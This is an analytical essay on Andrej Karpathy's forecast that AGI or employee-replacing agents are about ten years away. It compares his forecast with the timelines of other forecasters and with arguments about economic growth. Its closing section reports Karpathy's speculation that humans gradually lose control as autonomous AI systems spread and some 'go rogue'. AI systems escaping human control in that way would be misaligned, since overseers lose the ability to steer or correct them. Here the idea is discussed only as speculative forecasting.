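The ten-year figure appears in four separate claims: two from the interview's opening minutes, one in the episode's title and one in the post on X. These claims differ greatly in what a machine would have to do, so a customer who bought an agent in 2025 and a diplomat planning a treaty on AI could both quote Karpathy accurately and still be discussing different forecasts.

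### From using agents to replacing people

Karpathy's mildest claim was that "we'll be working with these things for a decade". It will come true if people are still using agents in 2035 and developers are still improving them, which is hardly an ambitious forecast. It sets no date for when an agent will be good enough for any particular job. Agents could replace accountants in 2028 and the claim would still hold, as long as people went on working with them. thezvi, who found Karpathy's timeline far too slow, agreed that people would be improving agents for a long time. He suggested 2026 as a better "year of the agent", with a bigger effect on the world in 2027 and a still bigger one in 2028.

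The claim about employees and interns is harder to satisfy. Karpathy's question to Patel about his staff tests an employer's preference, so price counts as well as skill. A podcaster might accept a slightly worse researcher who costs a twentieth as much.

"Employee or intern" also covers a wide range of ability. A manager expects to check an intern's work, but expects an experienced employee to know the business and notice when something is wrong. Ten years seems slow for agents to reach the intern's level, since Karpathy already used them every day, but fairly ambitious for them to reach the experienced employee's level. His complaint that agents forget what they are told applies to both levels, since even an intern remembers yesterday's instructions.

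Writing in Fortune, Coacci took the claim to mean that agents needed a decade "before they even work", which makes them sound useless until 2035. The article also says that "agent" has no single definition and that companies were already using agents for customer service and IT support.

### AGI, with and without physical work

Patel's title was "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do "any economically valuable task", a definition he took from OpenAI's early days. Taken literally, that includes repairing a roof and lifting a patient out of bed, which software alone could not do.

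Karpathy said that the first concession people make is to exclude physical work and count only digital knowledge work. He called this "a pretty major concession" but was willing to accept it. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organization METR, gives the common definition as matching or exceeding people at the vast majority of cognitive tasks. That definition also excludes physical work, and it weakens "any" to "the vast majority".

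Karpathy said he did not know the numbers, but guessed that work a person could do from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of the economy. If so, the concession to leave out physical work removes 80 to 90 percent of the economy from the definition. He added that the remaining work was still worth a few trillion dollars in the US alone, which is about right for an economy of roughly $30 trillion.

thezvi thought the guess was much too low and put the share at about 75 percent of economic value. He had asked Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, which estimated that 30 to 35 percent of work was purely knowledge work and 12 to 17 percent purely manual. He split the mixed remainder in half, which brought knowledge work to about 60 percent of tasks. He then assumed that it was worth twice as much as other work, and 60 percent of tasks at double value comes to three-quarters of the total.

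Karpathy counted jobs that someone could do entirely from home, whereas thezvi also counted the desk work inside other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping. An AI system could take over that record-keeping, but the hospital would still need the nurse. thezvi's figure better shows how much work AI could affect, while Karpathy's better shows how many whole jobs it could do without a body, though both rest on rough guesses.

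It is unclear from the title whether the decade includes physical work. Karpathy later told Patel that he expected machines to do much of the digital work and "eventually even the physical work some amount of time later". Most of the faults he had listed at the start, such as poor computer use, also concerned office work. Ten years therefore fits AGI for desk work better than AGI as he defined it. Even this narrower forecast is bold, because it covers every remote job from tax adviser to film editor.

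### A machine to hire for any job

In his post on X, Karpathy described the goal as an entity you would rather hire than a person for an arbitrary job. Like the employee test, this standard depends on the employer's preference, but it has the breadth of AGI. He did not limit "arbitrary job" to desk work, so read literally, it again includes physical jobs such as roofing.

A job also involves more than the tasks on a list. Karpathy's example was radiology, which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted would disappear as an occupation. Computer vision became very good at reading scans, yet the number of radiologists kept growing. Karpathy said this was because the job is messy and includes dealing with patients. Even if a machine matched a radiologist on every scan, a hospital might still prefer the radiologist. Ten years is a more ambitious forecast under this claim than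 under the other three.

These milestones don't all fit comfortably into the same ten-year forecast. An agent that can replace an intern has to arrive before a machine that can take any job, probably long before. If both are ten years away, Karpathy was either very cautious about interns or very optimistic about everything after them. thezvi's guess that Karpathy's "agent" already amounted to AGI would remove the conflict. A simpler explanation is that "about a decade" was an intuitive estimate, too imprecise to separate the two.

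This imprecision let both sides find support in the forecast. Journalists who called it a blow to the industry mostly relied on the remark that agents "just don't work" as employees, which they compared with a promise for 2025. Those who called ten years short were talking about AGI. A person could accept both judgments, because ten years is a long wait for a digital assistant but a short one for a machine that can do everyone's job.

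### The autonomy slider

Karpathy expected AI to take over a growing share of a job while people handled the rest, which he called an "autonomy slider". His example was the call center, where an employee has a series of short, similar conversations that each end with a change to a database. He thought this was among the easiest jobs to automate because the work is entirely digital and requires little knowledge of the rest of the company.

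Even there, he expected AI to handle about 80 percent of the volume and pass the other 20 percent to people, who would each supervise a team of five AIs. He thought new companies would build the tools for managing these teams and the same pattern would spread through the economy. He also expected some employers to cut too many jobs and then rehire people, so he wanted to wait a year or two before drawing conclusions from any cuts.

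Suppose a call center with 100 employees receives 1,000 calls a day, and AI answers 800, leaving 200 for people. If all calls took equally long, 20 employees could answer those. The center would probably need more than 20, because the calls AI passes on would tend to be difficult and somebody has to supervise. But it could still cut most of its staff without having an AI system that does any employee's whole job.

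An employee who loses their job this way has already been replaced, but someone waiting for AGI would say it has not arrived, because the center still cannot run without people. Karpathy's ten-year forecast is about the far end of the slider, and much of the disruption could come earlier.

thezvi tried to work out how much of the economy an 80 percent setting would affect. He assumed that the human fifth of the work would be worth more than its volume suggests, which leaves AI with 60 percent of the value. Applied to his 75 percent share for knowledge work, that is 45 percent of all economic value. The same calculation with Karpathy's 10 to 20 percent gives only 6 to 12 percent. The disagreement about what counts as knowledge work therefore matters a great deal to anyone trying to judge how big a change Karpathy was predicting.

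### Two tests that are easier to pass

Simon Willison had settled on a much looser definition a month before the interview. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he wrote that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or some other stopping point. Willison had collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter, and he wanted one that programmers could use without explaining it first.

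By that standard, agents had clearly arrived. In January 2025, Willison predicted that they would disappoint most of the people excited about them. That October, he wrote in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025) that he had been "entirely wrong" and that 2025 was the year of agents under any of the conflicting definitions.

That last part went too far, even by Willison's own account. In September he had called agents that replace human staff "science fiction", and after hearing Karpathy he agreed that such agents were definitely not coming in 2025. His reason in September was partly that machines, unlike people, cannot take responsibility for decisions. If an employee must be accountable, better models alone will not turn agents into employees by 2035 or any other date. Karpathy did not require accountability and asked only which worker an employer would choose,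 although an employer might well choose the one who can answer for mistakes.

Karpathy believed that an artificial employee was also "what the labs have in mind". OpenAI's official wording was vaguer. The press materials for its October 2025 developer event, which Willison quotes, defined an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". A program that books a restaurant table would meet that definition, so a company could advertise the year of agents without promising an artificial employee.

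Miessler accepted that a definition of AGI should be about replacing workers, but thought Karpathy's definition set the wrong test. In *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028*, Miessler (2023) had defined AGI as an AI system that could replace a knowledge worker on an average US salary. He put that salary at $87,342, using a Payscale study of 302 types of knowledge worker. He gave a 60 percent chance of AGI in 2025 and 90 percent in 2028.

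In his reply to Karpathy, Miessler argued that companies did not need to fix a model's weaknesses if they could compensate for them elsewhere in the system. For example, if a model cannot take in all of a company's documents at once, another part of the system can find the relevant ones. He also thought the bar, which was the performance of average workers, was low and would stay low because those workers were not improving, while the software was. In *Functional vs. Technical AGI* (2025), he had already set the bar at a knowledge worker from 2022.

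Miessler's complaint that Karpathy was judging bare models is mistaken. Karpathy also defined AGI as a "system", and the agents he said could not replace an employee were Claude and Codex, which combine a model with tools. Miessler's stronger point is that a company can dispense with an average worker long before a machine can do every valuable task. But his test is then close to Karpathy's own question of whether an agent can replace an employee. On that question, they mainly disagree about the date and about whether clever engineering can make up for a model that does not learn on the job. Miessler accepted Karpathy's technical criticisms but predicted that they would not matter.

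By July 2026, Miessler was 85 percent sure that his test had been met. In *I Think AGI Just Happened*, Miessler (2026) credited Claude Tag, an Anthropic product that takes assignments from employees in Slack. Fortune (2026) likewise described it as operating like a virtual employee. Miessler had read the documentation and watched a company webinar, but his most vivid evidence, a manager who replaces an administrator with one request, was a made-up example. In 2025 he had wanted a yes or no answer to whether companies were "actually replacing workers". He announced AGI before he had that answer, writing in 2026 that such layoffs were about to begin.

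### One coding agent, several verdicts

Suppose a software team gives a coding agent 100 tasks a month. The agent completes 80, an engineer reviews every change, and people finish the other 20. This arrangement is plausible. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Tag was landing 65 percent of that team's product engineering pull requests, which are proposed code changes. That figure shows how much of a team's coding an agent can do, though it is a share of the team's output and not a success rate.

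| Test | What would satisfy it | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's definition | Uses tools in a loop to reach a goal | Passes |
| OpenAI's definition | Works independently for a user | Passes, if later review is allowed |
| "Working with these things for a decade" | People still use and improve agents in 2035 | Fits, but cannot settle the claim |
| Autonomy slider | AI does most of the volume and people supervise | Passes |
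| Intern | A manager would rather give the agent an intern's work | Probably passes |
| Experienced employee | A manager would rather give the agent the whole job | Probably fails |
| Miessler's definition | Can replace an average knowledge worker | Disputed |
| AGI for desk work | Does any digital task as well as a person | Fails |
| AGI as Karpathy defined it | Does any valuable task, including physical work | Fails |
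| The post on X | You would hire it over a person for any job | Fails |

Whether an agent passes the employee test depends on what happens to the 20 unfinished tasks and whether the agent learns from the reviews. If an engineer has to correct the same mistake every month, Karpathy's complaint about memory still applies. If the software saves each correction and the agent uses it next time, the manager has less reason to prefer a person. The agent would still have to deal with colleagues and decide what was worth building, as many engineers do.

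Miessler could point out that the team may now need four engineers instead of five, which would eliminate one salary. Karpathy could reply, also correctly, that the remaining four have taken over the parts of the fifth engineer's job that the agent could not do.

None of this helps the agent with the AGI tests, because skill at programming is weak evidence of skill at other work. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, noted that models could finish software tasks that take a professional a full day but still struggled with complex work in the real world. If the coding agent improved its score from 80 tasks to 100, it would be a much better programmer but still could not run a shop.

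## How ten years compared with other forecasts of 2025

People who made AGI forecasts in 2025 rarely meant exactly the same thing by AGI, so a gap of a year or two between their dates means little. But the well-known dates ranged much more widely, from the end of 2025 to near the middle of the century. Karpathy's ten years end in October 2035, between those two dates.

The table below lists the main forecasts in rough order of date. Many of the company leaders' statements come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents a monthly survey of AI experts. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) collects the dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, three forecasters who expect AGI fairly soon. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil explains a much later date. The latest date comes from Katja Grace and colleagues'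 survey of researchers at the leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Event | Date forecast | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | December 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all people at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | January 2025 |
| Sam Altman | AGI | By January 2029 | January 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI, not further specified | 2029 | August 2025 |
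| Nikola Jurkovic | AI that can automate over 95 percent of the remote jobs of 2022 | About 2029 | July 2025 |
| Sam Altman | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | September 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | August 2025 |
| Eli Lifland | AGI, not further specified | About 2032 | June 2025 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | June 2025 |
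| Sam Altman | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", or about 2030 to 2038 | September 2024 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2031, then November 2033 | Start of 2025, then a year later |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI, or agents that can replace an employee | About 2035 | October 2025 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 | April 2025 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 | 2023 |

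The forecasters also attached different levels of confidence to their dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and Erdil gave medians, and Patel named dates on which he would take an even bet. Altman said he would be "very surprised" not to have such models by 2030, so his median was presumably earlier.

### What the company leaders expected

Musk made the boldest forecasts. Besides giving a date for AI to beat any single person, he put the chance that it would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100 percent. In August 2025, when someone on X predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied, "Your estimates are about right." That prediction includes physical work, so it matches Karpathy's literal definition of AGI better than most others in the table, but its date is five years earlier than his.

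Amodei's forecast became more cautious within weeks. Forethought quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he wrote that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". That 2030 limit is the main difference between his forecast and Karpathy's. If Karpathy's ten years was a median, he thought there was an even chance that AGI would still not exist in October 2035, nearly five years after Amodei's limit.

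Altman's forecasts are harder to compare with others because his target changed. In January 2025 he said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. That September, according to Fortune (2025), he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he expected "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030 that could do things people cannot. Software already does many things people cannot, so this forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

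Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the longest timeline of the four. In August 2025 he expected something one could reasonably call AGI in "maybe" five to ten years, and possibly nearer five. Wiblin recalls that Hassabis had thought three to five years more likely at the beginning of the year. Hassabis had therefore allowed for 2035 two months before Karpathy gave that date.

OpenAI published its own schedule shortly after the interview. In a livestream later that October, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said superintelligence could be less than a decade away, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*. The company expected an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. According to The Information, OpenAI's date for more advanced research was March 2028.

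Karpathy had also used an intern as his example, but he thought about ten years of work remained. This gap comes partly from the difference between the jobs. An intern in an AI laboratory can work entirely in code and run experiments whose results a computer checks, whereas Karpathy had in mind any work an employer might assign. But research at an AI laboratory was also the work Karpathy knew best, and his trouble with coding agents that autumn had made him doubt that AI would soon take it over.

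Karpathy's "5-10X" remark implied that the guests at his San Francisco party expected AGI in one to two years, or between October 2026 and October 2027. Amodei's date fits that window closely, and Musk's was even earlier. Karpathy's ten-year forecast was only about three times as long as Altman's, which pointed to January 2029. His remark accurately described the industry's shortest forecasts, but these included the forecasts of Amodei and Musk, who both ran AI companies, so the guests' view was not a fringe one.

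### The forecasters were moving toward him

Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then improve very quickly. The title suggests a firmer date than either of them held. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by August he had moved it to 2029, citing slightly slower progress than he had expected and better forecasting models. Lifland's median was about 2032, though he still gave AGI by 2027 a 15 to 20 percent chance. Jurkovic's expected wait grew from about three years to about four.

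FutureSearch had worked on the scenario's timeline and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. It warns that these quotations may not all refer to the same event. Of the three, only Jurkovic's has a precise definition.

Wiblin describes another change late in the year. As a technology improves, further improvements become harder to find, so a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its pace. *AI 2027* had left this out of its first model, and including it pushed the forecast dates back by one to two years.

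The combined forecast of a much larger group, the people who make predictions on the website Metaculus, also moved later. At the start of 2025 they expected the first general AI system in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033. The date moved by 28 months, but because a year had passed, the expected wait grew by only about 16 months, from six and a half years to a little under eight. Wiblin thought the change reflected the mood of the industry fairly well and described it as "not cataclysmic".

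Patel had also lengthened his timelines. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he attributed the change to spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show. The models could rewrite a transcript or pick out clips tolerably well, but they never improved with practice as his human editors did. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

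Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing receipts, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. When he interviewed Karpathy four months later, he said he had no idea how long that kind of learning would take, but his earlier estimate was three years sooner than Karpathy's.

One of the writers of *AI 2027* replied that he agreed with the essay's forecast for taxes and disagreed only with its forecast for learning, which he expected by the end of 2028. He thought AI that programs better than any person would speed up research so much that an invention due in 2032 at the normal pace would come within months. Karpathy doubted that kind of acceleration, which is partly why his timeline was longer than Patel's.

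### Why Erdil expected twenty years

Erdil, who has worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI, also doubted it, and tried to use revenue to estimate when AGI would arrive. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely. AI that could do all of it might bring in a similar sum. He then looked at the revenue growth of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI company. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same annual rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

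Erdil thought growth that fast was unlikely to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, but its growth rate fell to about a tenth of that after the dotcom boom. Nvidia's growth was already slowing in percentage terms. Allowing for a moderate slowdown, he put the median time until AI would automate all remote work at about 20 years, with around a 30 percent chance of it happening within ten.

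Erdil got a similar date by comparing computing power. If chips kept improving at their current rate and the world spent $10 trillion a year on them, AI systems in 20 years would have roughly ten times the computing power of all human brains. The comparison relies on a rough guess about the brain's computing power, and he treats it as only a good default.

According to Erdil, full automation of remote work within ten years requires almost everything to go right for the AI industry. Karpathy gave about the same date as his best guess. Karpathy relied on intuition and Erdil on revenue, so comparing them can't show who was right, but it makes Karpathy's remark that ten years should be "very bullish" easier to understand.

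Erdil was not an AI skeptic either. He noted that most people would consider his forecast aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus thought AI might need more than a century to reach that level. The Dwarkesh Podcast introduced him and Tamay Besiroglu as having "2045+ timelines", but the two had just founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

Erdil's date had also moved a long way. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 exchange about when AI could do 99 percent of remote jobs, his median was 40 years (about 2063), Kokotajlo's was 4 (about 2027), and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy said 13 (about 2036). By 2025 Erdil had moved his date earlier, to 2045, and Kokotajlo had moved his later, to 2029, which narrowed the gap between them from about 36 years to 16. Cotra's 2023 date, the middle of the three, is almost the same as Karpathy's.

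### What researchers and expert panels thought

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2047, twelve years after Karpathy's date. They disagreed widely, and according to Forethought, the middle 80 percent of their combined forecast ran from a few years to centuries. They answered two years before Karpathy spoke, and so before the reasoning models and coding agents of 2025.

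The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more recent. From June 2025 it questioned more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also questioned 60 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The first three rounds covered the world of 2030 but did not produce a date for AGI.

The institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms every software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer, and a slow one, in which AI remains a useful assistant. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, 28 percent to choose the slow one, and about half to choose something in between.

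The institute first reported the 23 percent as the probability of rapid progress. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. For example, a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55 percent of the vote may have a 90 percent chance of winning the election. The institute corrected its wording, but anyone who quotes the figure as a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030 repeats the error.

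The panel's median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030, compared with 6.8 percent on the existing trend. Experts also expected AI to assist with 18 percent of working hours, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. Both forecasts are compatible with agents being unable to replace an employee until 2035.

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differ from Karpathy's after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in spring 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Even those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance.

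*Introducing LEAP* found little sign that professors lowered these numbers while people in the industry agreed with their bosses. In 408 comparisons between the forecasts of different professions, it found only 32 statistically significant differences, about as many as chance would produce. Only 20 of the panel's members worked for the five leading AI companies, so these results are weak evidence of opinion inside any one laboratory. They do suggest that the heads of those companies held unusual views even within their own industry.

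### Altman's "few thousand days"

In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible "in a few thousand days (!)". Three thousand days from his post is December 2032, about eight years and two months later. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) gives a range of five and a half years (2,000 days) to nearly fourteen (5,000 days). Counted from Altman's post, that range runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

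Karpathy's date of October 2035 is about 4,040 days after Altman's post, well inside that range. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so Karpathy could also have described AGI as a few thousand days away without changing his forecast.

In Fortune, Morris called Altman "incredibly bullish", though he added that Altman was not predicting overnight change. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declares we could have superintelligence* said Altman believed humanity was on the brink of a revolution. TechSpot wrote that the moment was "a lot closer than you might think", while noting that OpenAI was trying to raise more than $6 billion. Thirteen months after Morris's article, Roytburg, also writing in Fortune, called Karpathy's ten years "sobering".

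Superintelligence is a harder goal than AGI, so Altman's forecast was bolder than Karpathy's even where the dates coincide. But Altman said only that it was possible and that it "may take longer", whereas Karpathy was giving his best guess. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2033 could honestly have written Altman's sentence. Karpathy needed more confidence to make his forecast, but his target was easier, so it is hard to say which man was more optimistic overall.

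thezvi read Altman's post as another forecast of about ten years, but thought Altman meant it as a warning that there was no time to lose, whereas Karpathy was telling people to slow down. By the time Karpathy spoke, Altman had also helped to raise expectations, writing in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

### How much a single date leaves out

The single dates given so far make the forecasters look further apart than they were. Patel wrote that timelines for AGI are "very lognormal". In a lognormal distribution with a median of ten years, arrival within five years is as likely as a wait of more than twenty.

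Patel chose this shape for much the same reason that Wiblin expected a "slower grind" after 2032. The computing power used for training had grown more than fourfold each year. Patel thought this growth could not continue past 2030 and that AGI therefore had its best chance this decade.

The size of the spread depends on a number called sigma. For a median wait of *m* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

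P(arrival within *t*) = Φ( ln(*t*/*m*) / σ )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. With a median of ten years and a limit of five, ln(5/10) is −0.69. If sigma is 0.7, dividing gives −0.99, and the chance is about 16 percent. If sigma is 1, the value stays at −0.69 and the chance rises to 24 percent. Arrival within two years, the party's date, gets only 1 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

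These figures are an illustration and not Karpathy's own.

Some other forecasters gave enough information to estimate their sigma. Erdil's 30 percent chance of arrival in half his median time corresponds to a sigma of about 1.3. Lifland's 15 to 20 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2027, with a median of 2032, corresponds to a sigma between 1 and 1.2. Both were less certain than either of the examples above. If Karpathy was as unsure as Erdil, he would have given AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by October 2030.

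Erdil's spread is so wide that the same formula gives a chance of about 15 percent within five years, almost the same as for a forecaster with a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.7. The two would give dates a decade apart but agree about how seriously a government should take the next five years.

### Where this leaves Karpathy

Karpathy's ten-year forecast was longer than those of the heads of the AI companies, except for the far end of Hassabis's range. It was also longer than those of the forecasters who followed AI most closely, but by much less than his "5-10X" suggests. His forecast was about two and a half times as long as Kokotajlo's and Jurkovic's, and about one and a half times as long as Lifland's and Patel's. It was only two years, or a quarter, longer than the Metaculus forecast after a year of delays. Because Karpathy's figure was an intuition, that gap is too small to mean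 much, so he and Metaculus roughly agreed.

Karpathy's ten-year timeline was about half as long as those of Erdil and the surveyed researchers. The gap with Erdil may be even larger than it looks, since Erdil was forecasting only remote work. Karpathy also expected much faster progress than the expert panel did, and his gap with the public was larger still. In the institute's survey, ordinary Americans predicted less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons.

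## Whether AI is transformative if growth stays at 2 percent

Karpathy expected AGI about seven years later than Sam Altman did, but he disagreed with the optimists much more about the economy. He told Patel that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, would keep growing at about 2 percent a year after AGI arrived, while Patel had 20 percent in mind.

An economy that grows 2 percent a year is 1.22 times as large after ten years, and one that grows 20 percent a year is 6.2 times as large. The United States economy, which was worth roughly $30 trillion, would grow to $37 trillion at the first rate and $186 trillion at the second.

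A ten-year delay would matter much less than growth staying at 2 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent until 2035 and then jumped to 20 percent, the economy of 2045 would be about 7.5 times its 2025 size, compared with 1.5 times without the jump. For anyone who hoped that AI would soon make the world rich, Karpathy's growth forecast was worse news than his date, although the headlines were about the date.

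*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

### The exchange over growth

Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy working at once would set off an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. Karpathy said yes, but called it "business as usual", because people had for centuries been automating work and using tools to build better ones. He counted the Industrial Revolution and Google Search as parts of the same process.

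He told Patel that he had once looked for AI in the GDP figures, expecting a rise. He then looked for computers and mobile phones, which he considered very transformative, and could not find them either. The early iPhone lacked the App Store and many other later features. People adopted such things slowly, so the gains were spread over many years and GDP stayed on the same curve. He expected AI to do the same.

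Patel asked Karpathy which growth curve he meant. Over the past 10,000 years, growth has sped up from almost nothing to 2 percent a year, but over the last two or three centuries it has been roughly steady. Karpathy had just agreed that AI would continue the acceleration. When Patel pressed him, he chose steady growth instead, and accepted Patel's summary that AI would keep growth at 2 percent, as the internet had.

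Karpathy overstated how invisible computers were in growth data. In an interview with Beckworth (2026), *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, the economist Basil Halperin recalled that US growth reached about 4 percent in the late 1990s. Many economists credit computers with much of that boom, but it faded within a few years, which is closer to Karpathy's picture than to Patel's.

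A technology can also have a large effect while growth stays steady. If growth would have fallen to 1 percent without computers, then computers were responsible for half of the 2 percent growth, even though the rate never changed. AI could have as large an effect and be just as hard to detect in the growth rate.

Patel replied that AGI would be different because "it's labor itself". He said that startup founders always want more talented people, and that AGI would be like adding 10 billion of them. Skilled immigrants find jobs or start companies without anyone having to work out how to fit them into the economy, and he expected AI workers to do the same.

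Karpathy answered that computers were labor too, and that they had eliminated many information-processing jobs without changing the growth rate. He gave self-driving cars as another example of computers doing labor. Computers are a good precedent for partial automation, because a clerk who lost work to one could move to work that computers could not do, but they are a weaker precedent for AGI, which by Karpathy's definition could do that work too.

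He replied that people wrongly imagine "God in a box", a finished machine that arrives one day and can do everything. He expected AI to do some things, fail at others and spread gradually. That seems likely during the transition to AGI. But a system that fails at valuable tasks is not yet AGI as he defined it, so his argument that growth will stay at 2 percent is more convincing for the years before AGI than for the years after.

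Patel also offered Hong Kong and Shenzhen as precedents for much faster growth. Both had grown by more than 10 percent a year for decades, because they had many capable people and relatively little capital. Patel acknowledged that this was catch-up growth. Shenzhen could buy machines already invented elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do. Still, these cities show that factories, roads and customers can keep pace with 10 percent growth.

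The Industrial Revolution is the better example, because growth in the leading economy of the day rose from 0.2 to 2 percent with no richer country to imitate. Karpathy was "a little bit suspicious" of the records from before then, and accused Patel of expecting a second magical event. Patel said there had been nothing magical about the first, because growth sped up even though someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would have found no single key invention.

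That makes Patel's case more plausible over a century, but not much more plausible over a decade. If the growth rate took 100 years to rise tenfold again, at an even pace, it would go from 2 percent to only about 2.5 percent in the first ten years. Karpathy could therefore be right about 2035 even if Patel is right about where AI eventually leads.

Neither persuaded the other. Karpathy said early in the argument that he was "pretty willing to be convinced", and at the end that he understood Patel's view but did not "intuitively feel" it. His growth forecast therefore rested on intuition, like his forecast of a decade for agents, but he seems to have held it less firmly.

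### Where faster growth would come from

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave Patel's argument a mathematical form in a 2018 model of AI and growth, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, call the seminal work on the subject. The model belongs to a family in which living standards rise because people have new ideas. Each idea is harder to find than the one before, so a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires ever more researchers, and in the long run

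*g* = *kn*

where *g* is the growth rate of income per person, *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and *k* depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *k* is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year, income per person does too.

Aghion and his coauthors showed that automating research tasks faster has the same effect as faster population growth. If the number of AI researchers grew by 20 percent a year, the same equation would give 20 percent growth. Patel made this argument without the equation at the end of the exchange, when he said that population growth had driven economic growth for most of history and that AI could make the population grow again. Under some assumptions the model gives infinite output in a finite time, which is a good reason not to apply it too far outside ordinary experience.

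Karpathy could still be right under the same model. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output. Suppose an economy needs remote work and all other work in fixed proportions, and AI starts doing the remote work at no cost. The people who did it move to the other work. If remote work was 20 percent of the total, Karpathy's upper guess, output rises by a quarter and then stops rising. With thezvi's figure of 75 percent, output quadruples.

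How much this adds to annual growth depends on how long adoption takes. A gain of 25 percent adds about 2.3 percentage points a year if companies adopt AI over ten years, and 0.7 points over thirty. A fourfold gain adds about 15 points a year over ten years and nearly 5 over thirty. So even on Karpathy's guess about remote work, growth would roughly double for a decade if adoption took ten years. Growth would stay near 2 percent only if adoption were slow or AI replaced growth that other inventions would have provided.

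In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to be adopted slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products, and reorganizing work around those products as separate steps. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take about as long, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous.

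Their essay supports Karpathy's account of diffusion, but software agents may spread faster than electric motors did because a company doesn't have to rebuild its premises to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe people learning to use a tool, but a machine that could really replace an employee, as in Patel's immigrant comparison, might do much of the reorganizing itself.

### A "very foreign" world

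Although Karpathy expected growth to stay at 2 percent, he told Patel that a civilization with superintelligent AIs would be "extremely foreign". He thought the most likely outcome was that people would gradually lose control and understanding of what was happening. They would keep adding AI systems everywhere, and fewer and fewer people would know how it all worked.

Patel objected that losing understanding is different from losing control. The president of the United States, for example, has a great deal of power without understanding most of what the government does. Karpathy accepted the distinction but expected people to lose both.

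He then described the sort of science fiction he would write about it. Many competing systems become more autonomous, rather than one machine taking over, and when some "go rogue", others fight them off. Each system might be acting for a person who is roughly in charge of it, but society as a whole could no longer steer toward the outcomes it wanted. He warned that he was speculating far beyond what he knew.

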